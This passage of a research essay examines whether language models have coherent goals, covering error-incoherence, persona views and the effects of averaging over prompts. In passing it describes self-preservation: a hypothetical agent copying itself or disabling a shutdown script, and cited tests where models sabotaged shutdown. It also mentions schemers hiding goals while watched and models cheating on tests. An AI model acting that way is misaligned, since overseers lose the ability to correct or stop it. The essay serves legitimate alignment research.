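Error-incoherence also depends on which answer researchers count as correct. Suppose a model answers a safety question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If A is the safe answer, its error-incoherence is 0.6, as in the earlier example. If the researchers decide that B is the safe answer, it falls to 0.4, even though the model's answers and their variance are the same. Mistakes in an answer key would have a similar effect, because a model that always gave the true answer would appear to have pure bias. Hägele and colleagues assume there are no such mistakes. Any mistakes would matter most for large models on easy questions, where few other errors remain, and might explain part of the fall in error-incoherence there.

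The score also depends on the formula. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. If each attempt counts as a nearly certain choice of one letter, the model with 60% accuracy scores more than 0.99 instead of 0.6, and a model that guesses at random among four options scores about 0.93 instead of 0.5. The researchers found the same trends with both versions, so the direction of their results is more trustworthy than any particular score.

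Measured inconsistency also depends on what counts as the same answer. Two programs with nothing else in common count as the same if they pass the same tests. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists usually given to texts with similar meanings. These questions had no target answer, so the researchers could measure variance but not bias. That variance may include differences in wording and emphasis as well as changes of position.

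Measured variance can depend heavily on whether we compare an agent's actions or its results. A hypothetical agent that wants to avoid being switched off might copy itself to another server in one run, disable the shutdown script in the next, and talk the operator out of shutting it down in a third. The variance is high if we compare its actions but zero if we compare the results, since the agent is still running every time. Skilled pursuit of a goal often looks like this, because the best means change with the circumstances. A commenter on RobertM's post similarly noted that the best strategy in poker or rock-paper-scissors involves choosing at random, so a perfect player's moves vary a lot.

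Error-incoherence also groups together failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or fail to look up a fact that was one click away. It might also have all the relevant information and still act badly, and only this last failure resembles having the wrong values. Researchers could partly separate these cases by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to look up the fact, and seeing which failures disappear.

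### The argument over the word "incoherence"

RobertM's main complaint is that the paper defines incoherence technically but draws conclusions that rely on the everyday meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, yet it is almost maximally incoherent under the technical definition because more than 99.9% of its error comes from variance. RobertM asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals of its own. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

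The co-author replied that the model with tiny bias really would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would vary between copies of the model and over time. RobertM also accused the paper of ignoring deceptive schemers, models that behave well while people are watching and pursue other goals later. The co-author answered that scheming is a clear case of bias, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that its developers don't want.

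That is true of everything a schemer does over its lifetime, but not of what researchers would measure in a test. A schemer that tried its best on every test question would make only ordinary mistakes, and those could be as scattered as an honest model's. As RobertM argued, high error-incoherence on a benchmark therefore does little to rule out such a schemer.

Another commenter, David Johnston, partly defended the paper. If an AI system had powerful general abilities and the wrong goal, we'd expect its failures to be consistent, since it would usually find the best way to achieve that goal rather than act at random. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system doesn't fit this description. Johnston thought this evidence was extremely weak for much more capable systems, which seems about right. It would be stronger if the tests had given models a chance to pursue a wrong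 goal.

Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. As an example of the second kind, a developer who rewards a model for passing tests may get one that reliably cheats on them. They believe this second kind was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if objectives are badly specified. So even on their account, a highly capable model could fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal if its training had rewarded that goal.

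The team accepted some of the criticism, conceding in one reply that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and proposing the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency". They also listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

The wording changes are small but meaningful. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, describes models as becoming more incoherent as they reason for longer, while the revised paper applies this description to "their failures". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and the incoherence of errors, and call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.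 They kept their example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Are optimisers rare?

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps reliably reduce some fixed quantity, such as the distance to a goal. The researchers argue that the set of optimisers has "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a dynamical system picked at random has zero probability of being an optimiser, just as a dart that lands at random on a line has zero probability of hitting the exact midpoint.

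RobertM responded by quoting a rebuttal by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English and systems that can do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers train systems rather than picking them at random, and much of that training rewards success at long and difficult tasks.

The co-author agreed with the rebuttal and said it was the point: developers have to work hard for almost every interesting property, including optimisation. They reduce the total error without controlling how it divides into bias and variance, so the remaining error could be either. This position is reasonable, but it means the measure-zero argument shows very little. Pursuing the right goal also has measure zero, so we can't use the argument to predict whether a model will learn to pursue goals reliably before or after it learns the right ones.

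How rare optimisers are also depends on which goals we count. Under Shah's construction, every deterministic system perfectly maximises some utility function. Optimisers are rare only if we fix a goal in advance or count only fairly simple goals. Restricting the goals in this way is sensible, but it is a choice about how we describe systems.

Their better theoretical argument is that small random errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. If each step pushes a system off course by one unit in a random direction, it will typically be about 10 units off after 100 steps. A system can avoid this by checking its position and steering back, much as a programmer catches mistakes by running tests after each change. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions such as deleting a database. How inconsistent models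 become on long tasks should therefore depend heavily on how well they notice and fix their own mistakes, which developers have strong reasons to improve.

### Counting contradictions instead of errors

Frontier models look more consistent when inconsistency is measured differently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly coherent agent can give different answers to the same question if the question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care. It cites tests in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. Most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

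They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the split across these positions, which is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. A split of 19 to 1 scores 0.20, equivalent to about 1.2 equally common positions.

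The frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim the results prove that frontier models are coherent.

Graham and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues, but both can be true. Error-incoherence measures only the composition of errors, however rare they are, whereas Graham and colleagues count all the answers. A model that is right 99 times out of 100 and wrong in a different way each time would be very consistent by their measure but very inconsistent by error-incoherence. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data behind *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite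 trend. Their method needs no target, so it avoids one of the choices that affect error-incoherence, but it relies on a judge's view of which answers are incompatible.

They found far more contradictions in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers use such models to study what a misaligned AI might be like, and usually make them by giving an ordinary model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4.1, extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code. This training raised the average entropy by between 0.10 and 0.85, and an increase of 0.85 multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3. The two most inconsistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain some of their inconsistency. Two other models had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics, and mixing ordinary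 data into their training brought their consistency back to normal.

These results give the hot-mess view some unexpected support, because models that researchers had described as misaligned did not have a stable position. When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained on insecure code who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers every time. A model trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

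However, comparing separate attempts can't show how consistent a model is within each one. A model might adopt a different identity in each of 20 conversations but keep that identity and its goals throughout each one. It would be highly inconsistent by both teams' measures, even though it could be quite single-minded within any one conversation.

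## The view that goals belong to characters, not to the model

If a model can take on a different identity in each conversation and keep it to the end, it may be a mistake to ask what the model wants. Macbeth wants the Scottish throne, but nobody concludes that Shakespeare wanted it too, and some researchers think of language models in a similar way. A single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can produce a huge range of characters, including the default assistant. Each character may have fairly consistent goals, even though the weights have no single ranking of outcomes.

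### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave an early statement of this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They drew on the pseudonymous writer janus, who had described language models as simulators the year before. They wrote mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. If the text so far is a conversation with a helpful assistant, a base model continues it with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The model may well continue as the rejected lover if the text reads like a love triangle.

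Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of Twenty Questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. Many characters are compatible with the start of a conversation, and each reply rules some of them out.

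If so, a goal a chatbot reports may not have existed before the report. But Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down in notes the player can't see. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, so their characters could settle on a goal early and keep to it.

"Role-Play with Large Language Models" concludes that the simulator, the model that produces the characters, has no goals of its own and that "it is role-play all the way down". The paper also concedes that this matters less once a character can act. A chatbot playing a blackmailer can send a real threat if it has access to email.

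### Persona selection

Before releasing a base model as a chatbot, developers put it through post-training, which rewards helpful and harmless replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, that the model could already produce. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply in it.

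This view explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code mentions harm. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious too. The training doesn't have this effect if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to be a bully if adults praise her for bullying, but learns to act if they praise her for playing a bully in a school play.

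The account also suggests where some strange goals come from. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably took the goal from such writing.

### Four possible owners of a goal

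*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several views on which entity has the beliefs and desires people attribute to a chatbot. Four candidates matter most for goals, and coherence would require different behavior from each.

| Candidate | What would count as coherence |
|---|---|
| The weights | The same ranking of outcomes under every prompt, whichever character is speaking |
| One conversation | The same ranking from the first message to the last |
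| The default assistant | The same ranking in every conversation in which the assistant is speaking |
| A system of many instances | Copies that work towards the same results and don't undo each other's work |

The weights are the least promising candidate for what has the goals. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects them partly because a model's behaviour varies so much between contexts. A single conversation is a better candidate. Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token using 64,000 separate links to its processing of the first 100, so a goal could persist internally without appearing in the text. However, the model computes all this from the text, so a fresh run on the same text would rebuild it. A user can also ask the assistant to play a villain halfway through, which puts two characters in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates of their own, a character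 within one conversation and a character across all the conversations in which it appears.

An assistant character can be coherent even if the system as a whole is not. Suppose one copy of an assistant helps a tenant keep her rent down while another helps her landlord raise it. Each conversation is consistent, and so is the character, because it always helps its user. But the two copies work against each other, and together they have no preference about the rent.

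### Same weights, different rankings

The simplest evidence that rankings depend on the character comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had a model simulate politicians. In their main political comparison, Llama 3.3 70B played more than 30 politicians and party averages and chose between 150 policy proposals. The simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had nearly the same utilities, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the simulated Sanders and Trump was 0.13, which means that one politician's utilities account for less than 2% of the variation in the other's.

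This shows that a fitted utility function might describe only the character that is answering. The weights could still encode a separate ranking, just as an impressionist can imitate both Sanders and Trump and still have her own politics.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied a wider range of characters and also looked inside the models. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, choose which of two tasks to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. They fitted separate utilities for the default assistant and for six characters, each created with a paragraph of instructions: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it is conscious, and an evil character who enjoys suffering.

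The highest correlation between any two characters was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, for the slacker and the evil character. The assistant and the evil character had a correlation of −0.15. However, Gilg and colleagues deliberately picked characters with different preferences from a longer list, so these figures don't show how much characters usually differ. Telling the model "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed its utilities, which had a correlation of 0.975 with those of the default assistant on a sample of 200 tasks.

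The characters shared some internal machinery. Gilg and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict the assistant's utilities from the model's internal activity, then applied it to activity recorded while the model played the evil character. If the formula had picked up only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a correlation of about −0.15 with the evil character's utilities, but the correlation was +0.24. Adjusting the activity along the direction the formula had found also changed which of two tasks the characters chose. On average, the six characters picked a task about 5% of the time when the adjustment went against it and 95% of the time when the adjustment favoured it.

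The weights seem to contain a way of marking an option as good that is partly shared across characters, but the character determines which options are marked, so this falls short of a shared goal. This finding may not hold for larger models, because the same kind of adjustment had no comparable effect on Qwen 3.5 122B.

### How stable is the assistant?

Most of this would matter only to people who ask for role play if the default assistant rarely gave way to other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly three open models stay in character. They recorded each model's internal activity while it answered questions in 275 roles. The main difference between roles was how much they resembled the assistant. Reviewers and consultants resembled it most, and bards and ghosts least. The researchers then tracked each model's position on this scale during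 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another AI playing the user for up to 15 turns.

The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody had asked them to play a role. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three AIs played the user. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

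The models mostly seemed to be reacting to what the user had just written, not sliding gradually as the paper's term "persona drift" suggests. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before.

These results cast doubt on one piece of evidence for stable values. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities barely changed over a long context, but that context was software engineering, the kind of conversation where Lu and colleagues found little drift. A long conversation with a distressed user would be a harder test.

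On the other hand, a model's position on the scale doesn't show which outcomes it prefers. A model might adopt a more poetic voice and still make the same choices, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure utilities as the conversations went on. They did test how models responded to harmful requests after playing different roles. Models further from the assistant were more likely to comply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but the role mattered too. Models that had played demons complied more often than those that had played angels, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

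Further training can change the character much more thoroughly. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B on 1,485 examples, about half of them written in the voice of a sadist and the rest containing bad medical and financial advice. Afterwards the model picked the harmful task in 78% of choices, yet its scores on tests of general knowledge and maths stayed within about a point of the original model's. The training also seems to have changed how the model represented its preferences. The formula trained on the original assistant could not predict the sadist's utilities (the correlation was −0.10).

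### What pooling loses

How much a pooled utility function hides depends on how often each character appears. Suppose a model produces only the assistant and the evil character from Gilg and colleagues' experiment, and a researcher puts their utilities on the same scale and averages them, weighted by how many conversations each character appears in.

| Share of conversations with the assistant | Correlation of the average with the assistant | Correlation of the average with the evil character |
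|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 0.999 | −0.14 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the assistant character appears in nearly all conversations, the pooled utilities describe it almost perfectly and are a good guide to how the model usually behaves. But they give no information about the evil character, which could be a serious omission if one conversation in a hundred can do a lot of damage. If the two characters appear equally often, the pooled utilities describe neither well.

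Splitting a model into characters carries the same danger as splitting outcomes, which made Maurice's travel choices consistent. We can remove any contradiction between two answers by attributing them to different characters, and if every answer had its own character, no model could be incoherent. Beckmann and Butlin describe a standard from Goldstein and Lederman that limits this. Under that standard, the beliefs and desires we attribute should be fairly simple and predict behaviour well, and we shouldn't divide the system too finely.

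Gilg and colleagues' characters meet this standard reasonably well. The instructions specified each character before it made any choices, and the results fit the instructions. For example, the mathematician's favourite tasks were about maths and physics, and its least favourite were stories and a dialogue. The standard is harder to apply when researchers infer a character afterwards. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, but it began its reply with "No" and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray an assistant that is knowledgeable but says no to simple yes-or-no questions about maths. That may be right, but a similar story could explain almost any contradiction.

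*A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, which suggests a better test. If a character is real in this sense, seeing one of its traits should help us predict others we haven't seen. The link between insecure code and hostility to humans passes this test, but the reply about 3 + 5 doesn't unless the supposed character also predicts other behavior.

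### Dispositions that persist across characters

Some of a model's dispositions show up even when the assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails that it would work out how best to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, including ones that swapped which task went with heads and which with tails. The base model gave heads and tails roughly equal probability.

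Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject whenever researchers gave it the start of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text. These results count against the strict view that a model is a neutral simulator with no leanings of its own, at least after post-training. They are less of a problem for a moderate version of that view, since the assistant's traits might have spread to everything else the model writes.

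A more worrying explanation is that the model itself has goals and plays the assistant only when that serves them. People who hold this view often compare the model to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If the same agent were behind every character, we might expect to find traces of its preferences in all of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such traces in their formulas' errors. When a formula trained on one character was wrong about another, its errors leaned towards the first character's preferences, not towards a set common to all the characters. This is only mild evidence against a hidden agent, because such simple formulas could easily miss one.

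Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the mechanism that selects characters pursues a goal that none of the characters has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users talking. It might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. One character might be a sincere friend and another a sincere critic, and neither would be trying to prolong the conversation. A researcher who studied each character separately would miss this goal, but it could show up in data pooled across all of them.

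## Does averaging over prompts reveal preferences or create them?

Even when the same assistant character gives every answer, researchers usually average over the order of the options, and often over several wordings. Averaging can reveal a weak preference that is hard to see in single answers. It can also produce a ranking that most of the wordings contradict, or show no clear ranking even though each wording gives one.

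### Cycles that average into a ranking

Suppose a researcher asks a model about three outcomes, x, y and z, in three wordings, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

| | x or y? | y or z? | x or z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | x | y | z |
| Second wording | y | z | x |
| Third wording | x | y | x |
| All three | x, 2 to 1 | y, 2 to 1 | x, 2 to 1 |

The answers form a cycle under the first wording, the reverse cycle under the second, and a ranking only under the third. Yet the pooled answers are transitive, with x above y and y above z. A dealer who used only one of the first two wordings could still take money from this model indefinitely.

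A Thurstonian fit, which gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities, hints that something is wrong. If all the variances are equal, a two-to-one preference corresponds to a gap of 0.43 on the scale that goes into Φ. Two such gaps put x 0.86 above z, and Φ(0.86) is about 0.81, so the first two comparisons imply that the model will pick x over z about 81% of the time. It does so only 67% of the time. Fitting all three pairs at once spreads the error across them, giving predictions of about 61%, 61% and 72%.

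Researchers will miss this if they only count how often the fit picks the right winner, because it picks the right winner in all three pairs. Letting the variances differ, as Mazeika and colleagues do, can hide the problem almost completely. With narrow curves for x and y and a wide one for z, the predictions can be 67%, 67% and 68%. (There is less room for this with 500 outcomes, since each variance has to suit every pair that its outcome appears in.)

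Averaging can also destroy coherence. Three wordings of a prompt could produce the same rankings as the three characters in the Condorcet example: x–y–z, y–z–x and z–x–y. Each wording gives a consistent ranking, but the pooled answers form a cycle. The best fit with equal variances gives all three outcomes the same utility, so the model looks indifferent even though it had a definite preference under each wording.

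I designed these examples to give the result they do, and averaging can't reliably turn pure noise into order. If a model tossed a coin for every pair under every wording, the majority answer for each pair would also be random, and a quarter of all triples would still form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate below 1% in the largest models, so the answers must have shared some tendency.

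The lean could be slight, though. Suppose a model's answers follow a fixed ranking only 60% of the time, independently for each pair and wording. Under any one wording, 24% of triples form cycles, compared with 25% for coin tosses. If we pool 101 wordings and take the majority answer for each pair, about 98% of pairs follow the ranking and only 2% of triples form cycles. The ranking is real in the sense that it helps predict new answers, but it gets 40% of them wrong. A low cycle rate after pooling mostly shows that we asked often enough to detect the ranking.

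### Always picking A

Averaging over order also raises a problem, because some models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were least decisive. GPT-4o often picked "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

*Utility Engineering* argues in an appendix that models express indifference by choosing the same letter whichever order the options appear in. A model that has to choose but has no preference may settle on one letter as a placeholder. Averaging over both orders turns that into a 50–50 split between the options, which on this account is the right result.

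Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o picked the car over \$1,000 in both orders, and \$10,000 over the car in both orders. When the sum was \$3,000, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". Its answers depended on the amount, so it wasn't ignoring the question. They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

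Another interpretation is that GPT-4o does have a preference between the car and \$3,000, but its bias toward whichever option is labeled A is stronger. For example, it might value the car at \$5,000, but value any option 1.8 times as much when it is labeled A.

- **\$1,000:** even as option A, the money counts for only \$1,800, so the car wins in both orders.
- **\$3,000:** as option A, the money counts for \$5,400 and beats the car. When the car is option A, it counts for \$9,000 and beats the money.
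- **\$10,000:** even as option A, the car counts for only \$9,000, so the money wins in both orders.

These are exactly the answers GPT-4o gave, from a model that thinks the car is worth two-thirds more than \$3,000.

The better fit doesn't show which of the two readings is right. A utility function can't represent a bonus for a letter, and averaging cancels that bonus whether it reflects indifference or overrides a weak preference. The fit should therefore improve in both cases.

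The indifference reading also has a problem with small changes. Someone exactly indifferent between a car and \$3,000 should prefer \$3,100 to the car. The model with the 1.8 bonus would keep picking A for any sum from about \$2,800 to \$9,000. If we record all of those as ties, the car is exactly as good as both \$3,000 and \$8,000, which can't be true of a model that prefers more money to less. That range is better described as a gap in the model's preferences, which is a failure of completeness. The example in *Utility Engineering* includes only three sums, so it doesn't show how wide GPT-4o's range is.

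Several tests would help to separate the readings:

- Researchers could raise the sum in small steps. A narrow range of "always A" would suggest indifference, and a wide one would suggest a gap or a strong bias.
- They could add a "no preference" option to the same pairs. An indifferent model should use it where it had been repeating a letter, and not elsewhere. GPT-4o did choose "No preference" for every pair of countries in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which favours the indifference reading there, although that experiment used rating scales instead of letters.
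- They could weaken the pull of the letter by changing the labels. If it had been overriding weak preferences, some of them should now appear, and they should fit the rest of the ranking.
- With open models, they could read the probability of each letter directly. A model that gives "A" a probability of 99% in one order and 80% in the other always seems to pick A in a small sample, but it leans towards one of the outcomes.

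The first and last tests are cheap, and the last would show a lean that ten sampled answers can easily miss.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. However, the strength of a model's preference could change when the investments were reordered or when a third was added that was worse in every way. These changes affected which investment the model picked only when it was nearly indifferent. Both the view that averaging reveals preferences and the view that it creates them predict this, because a fixed bonus for position matters most when little else separates the options.

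### What happens when the model can think

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no obviously right answer and collected 20 answers for each order of the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so averaged over both orders, it picked each side 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 usually changed its letter when the options were swapped, picking the same side 93% of the time. An index of how firmly a model chooses would give Opus 4.8 the same score on this dilemma as a model that had judged the two sides equal.

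They then asked the same questions through different software. They counted a dilemma as "locked" if the most common answer was the same letter in both orders, and scored firmness from 0 (every dilemma split 50–50) to 1 (the same side every time).

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Through Anthropic's command-line program | 61% | 0.34 |
| Directly, without reasoning | 39% | 0.66 |
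| Directly, with reasoning | 22% | 0.64 |

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas, so the last two figures are not evidence of a bias towards a letter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed even more. It was locked on all 18 dilemmas when run through a program that restricted its reasoning, and on 22% when it could reason freely.

A change of software made Opus 4.8's choices nearly twice as firm, which shouldn't have happened if the model had been repeating "B" because it was stably indifferent. Most of that change came before anyone turned reasoning on, so reasoning doesn't explain most of it. Those who think the model was indifferent could answer that the software changes the prompt, and that a model may form a preference it didn't have before, as people do when pressed on a question they had never considered. Won and colleagues accept that the answers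 with reasoning aren't the model's "true" values. But on either account, averaging made the original 50–50 result from one program look like a fact about Opus 4.8's values.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor telling models that the options are in random order eliminates the bias. It also reviews evidence that the bias depends more on an option's label than on its position. The standard question in *Utility Engineering* always puts A first, so swapping the outcomes can't show whether a model favors the letter or the first position. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias in either case.

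### How much depends on order

Order effects are large in some recent models and almost absent in others. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models 960 questions each about an investment. The short-term option paid \$20,000 in six months, and the long-term one paid between \$100,000 and \$500,000 in ten years. They varied the order, the labels, the size of the long-term payment, the description of the situation and the date by which the money mattered. When they gave no such date, four of the models chose the long-term option at these rates:

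| Model | Long-term option second | Long-term option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |

The averages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 describe those models well. Sonnet 4.6 averages 55%, but it nearly always picks whichever option comes second.

Sonnet 4.6 may still have a slight lean towards the long-term option, and the average isn't a good measure of it. Suppose position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a choice, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The log-odds of picking the long-term option are 2.75 when it comes second and −1.59 when it comes first. The midpoint, 0.58, is the lean towards the long-term option, and the distance from the midpoint to either figure, 2.17, is the pull of second place. Without that pull, the model would pick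 the long-term option 64% of the time instead of 55%. Averaging percentages therefore pushes preferences towards 50–50 when the order effect is strong. (This treats all the questions as alike, and there were only 48 in each order. The lean rests on eight exceptions to "pick the second" in one direction and three in the other, so it could be chance.)

Results from a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, suggest a third explanation of order effects. When the prompt said the money mattered in two years' time, only the six-month option could pay out by then. The model's answer changed every time the options were swapped, so its average was 50%. If it had understood the deadline, it would have chosen the short-term option. If it had ignored the deadline, \$500,000 should have swayed its choice more than \$100,000, but the amount made almost no difference. The model seems to have been unable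 to determine which option was better, and to have chosen by position instead. When the deadline was six months or ten years, exactly matching one of the options, it gave the same answer in both orders every time. A 50–50 score can therefore also come from confusion, which has little to do with what the model values.

Order can also dilute an otherwise clear preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses tests of whether models favour texts written by AI. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, its choice depended on the order for 72% of the items. On the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it picked the AI-written text 83% of the time, but its overall rate was 63%. The 83% figure is better for learning how content influences the model's choice, and the 63% figure is better for predicting how often it will pick AI-written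 text. Position bias can also change between runs. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time and then 49%.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which a model could answer each question or abstain. Using one fixed arrangement of the options instead of averaging over three changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the position of the options alone decided whether the model abstained. These changes went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, so they matter little for estimating the overall rate but do matter for predicting how the model will treat a particular question.

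### Different questions about the same thing

Averaging over two reasonable kinds of question is harder to justify than averaging over the order of the options.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, a flat or a hotel room, then asked about that person's preferences in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

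A model's estimates of what someone would pay should agree with the discounts it gives when asked directly. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to \$500 for flight A and \$440 for flight B, and both cost \$400. Flight B should then need a \$60 discount to be as attractive as flight A. If the model answers \$20 when asked for the discount directly, no single set of dollar values fits both answers.

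Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and tested whether any set of values could fit the average answers. They let each item have any value and assumed only that paying a dollar more always makes an offer one dollar worse. All six models failed the test. Answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than sampling noise could explain in 42% to 88% of each model's 48 comparisons. The figure was 85% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% for GPT-5.5.

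Most of these disagreements were about the strength of a preference. The two questions clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six out of 48 comparisons (2% to 13%). Buchanan and Foster similarly found that rankings hold up better than strengths. Even the best-fitting values missed the average answers by about 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

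The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so these results are only indirect evidence about the models' own. But they do show that asking 15 times reduces the random noise in each average without closing the gap between the two kinds of question. If researchers pooled answers of \$60 and \$20, they would report \$40, perhaps with a narrow margin of error, even though neither question would support that figure.

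*Randomness, Not Representation* found similar problems with opinion surveys. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The researchers varied whether the answer options ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse, and whether models replied with a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

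That benchmark exaggerates the instability because a country's score is an average over many people, so countries differ much less than individuals do. 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale. The experiment also didn't measure how much people's answers change when the scale is reversed. Still, the researchers set the models to give their most probable answers, so most of the change in their answers must have come from the format rather than random sampling.

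They also had the models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural styles, with 100 pairs for each of six contrasts. Asking for a rationale before the rating had the largest effect, up to 0.77 on their measure. Changing the role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach had an effect of up to 0.37. Changing the number of points on the scale, the most clearly irrelevant of the three changes, had the smallest effect, never above 0.09. Writing a rationale can bring in reasons that a quick rating would miss, so a different rating afterwards isn't necessarily inconsistent. But averaging the ratings from before and after would describe neither the quick judgement nor the considered one.

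### Averaging away inconsistency

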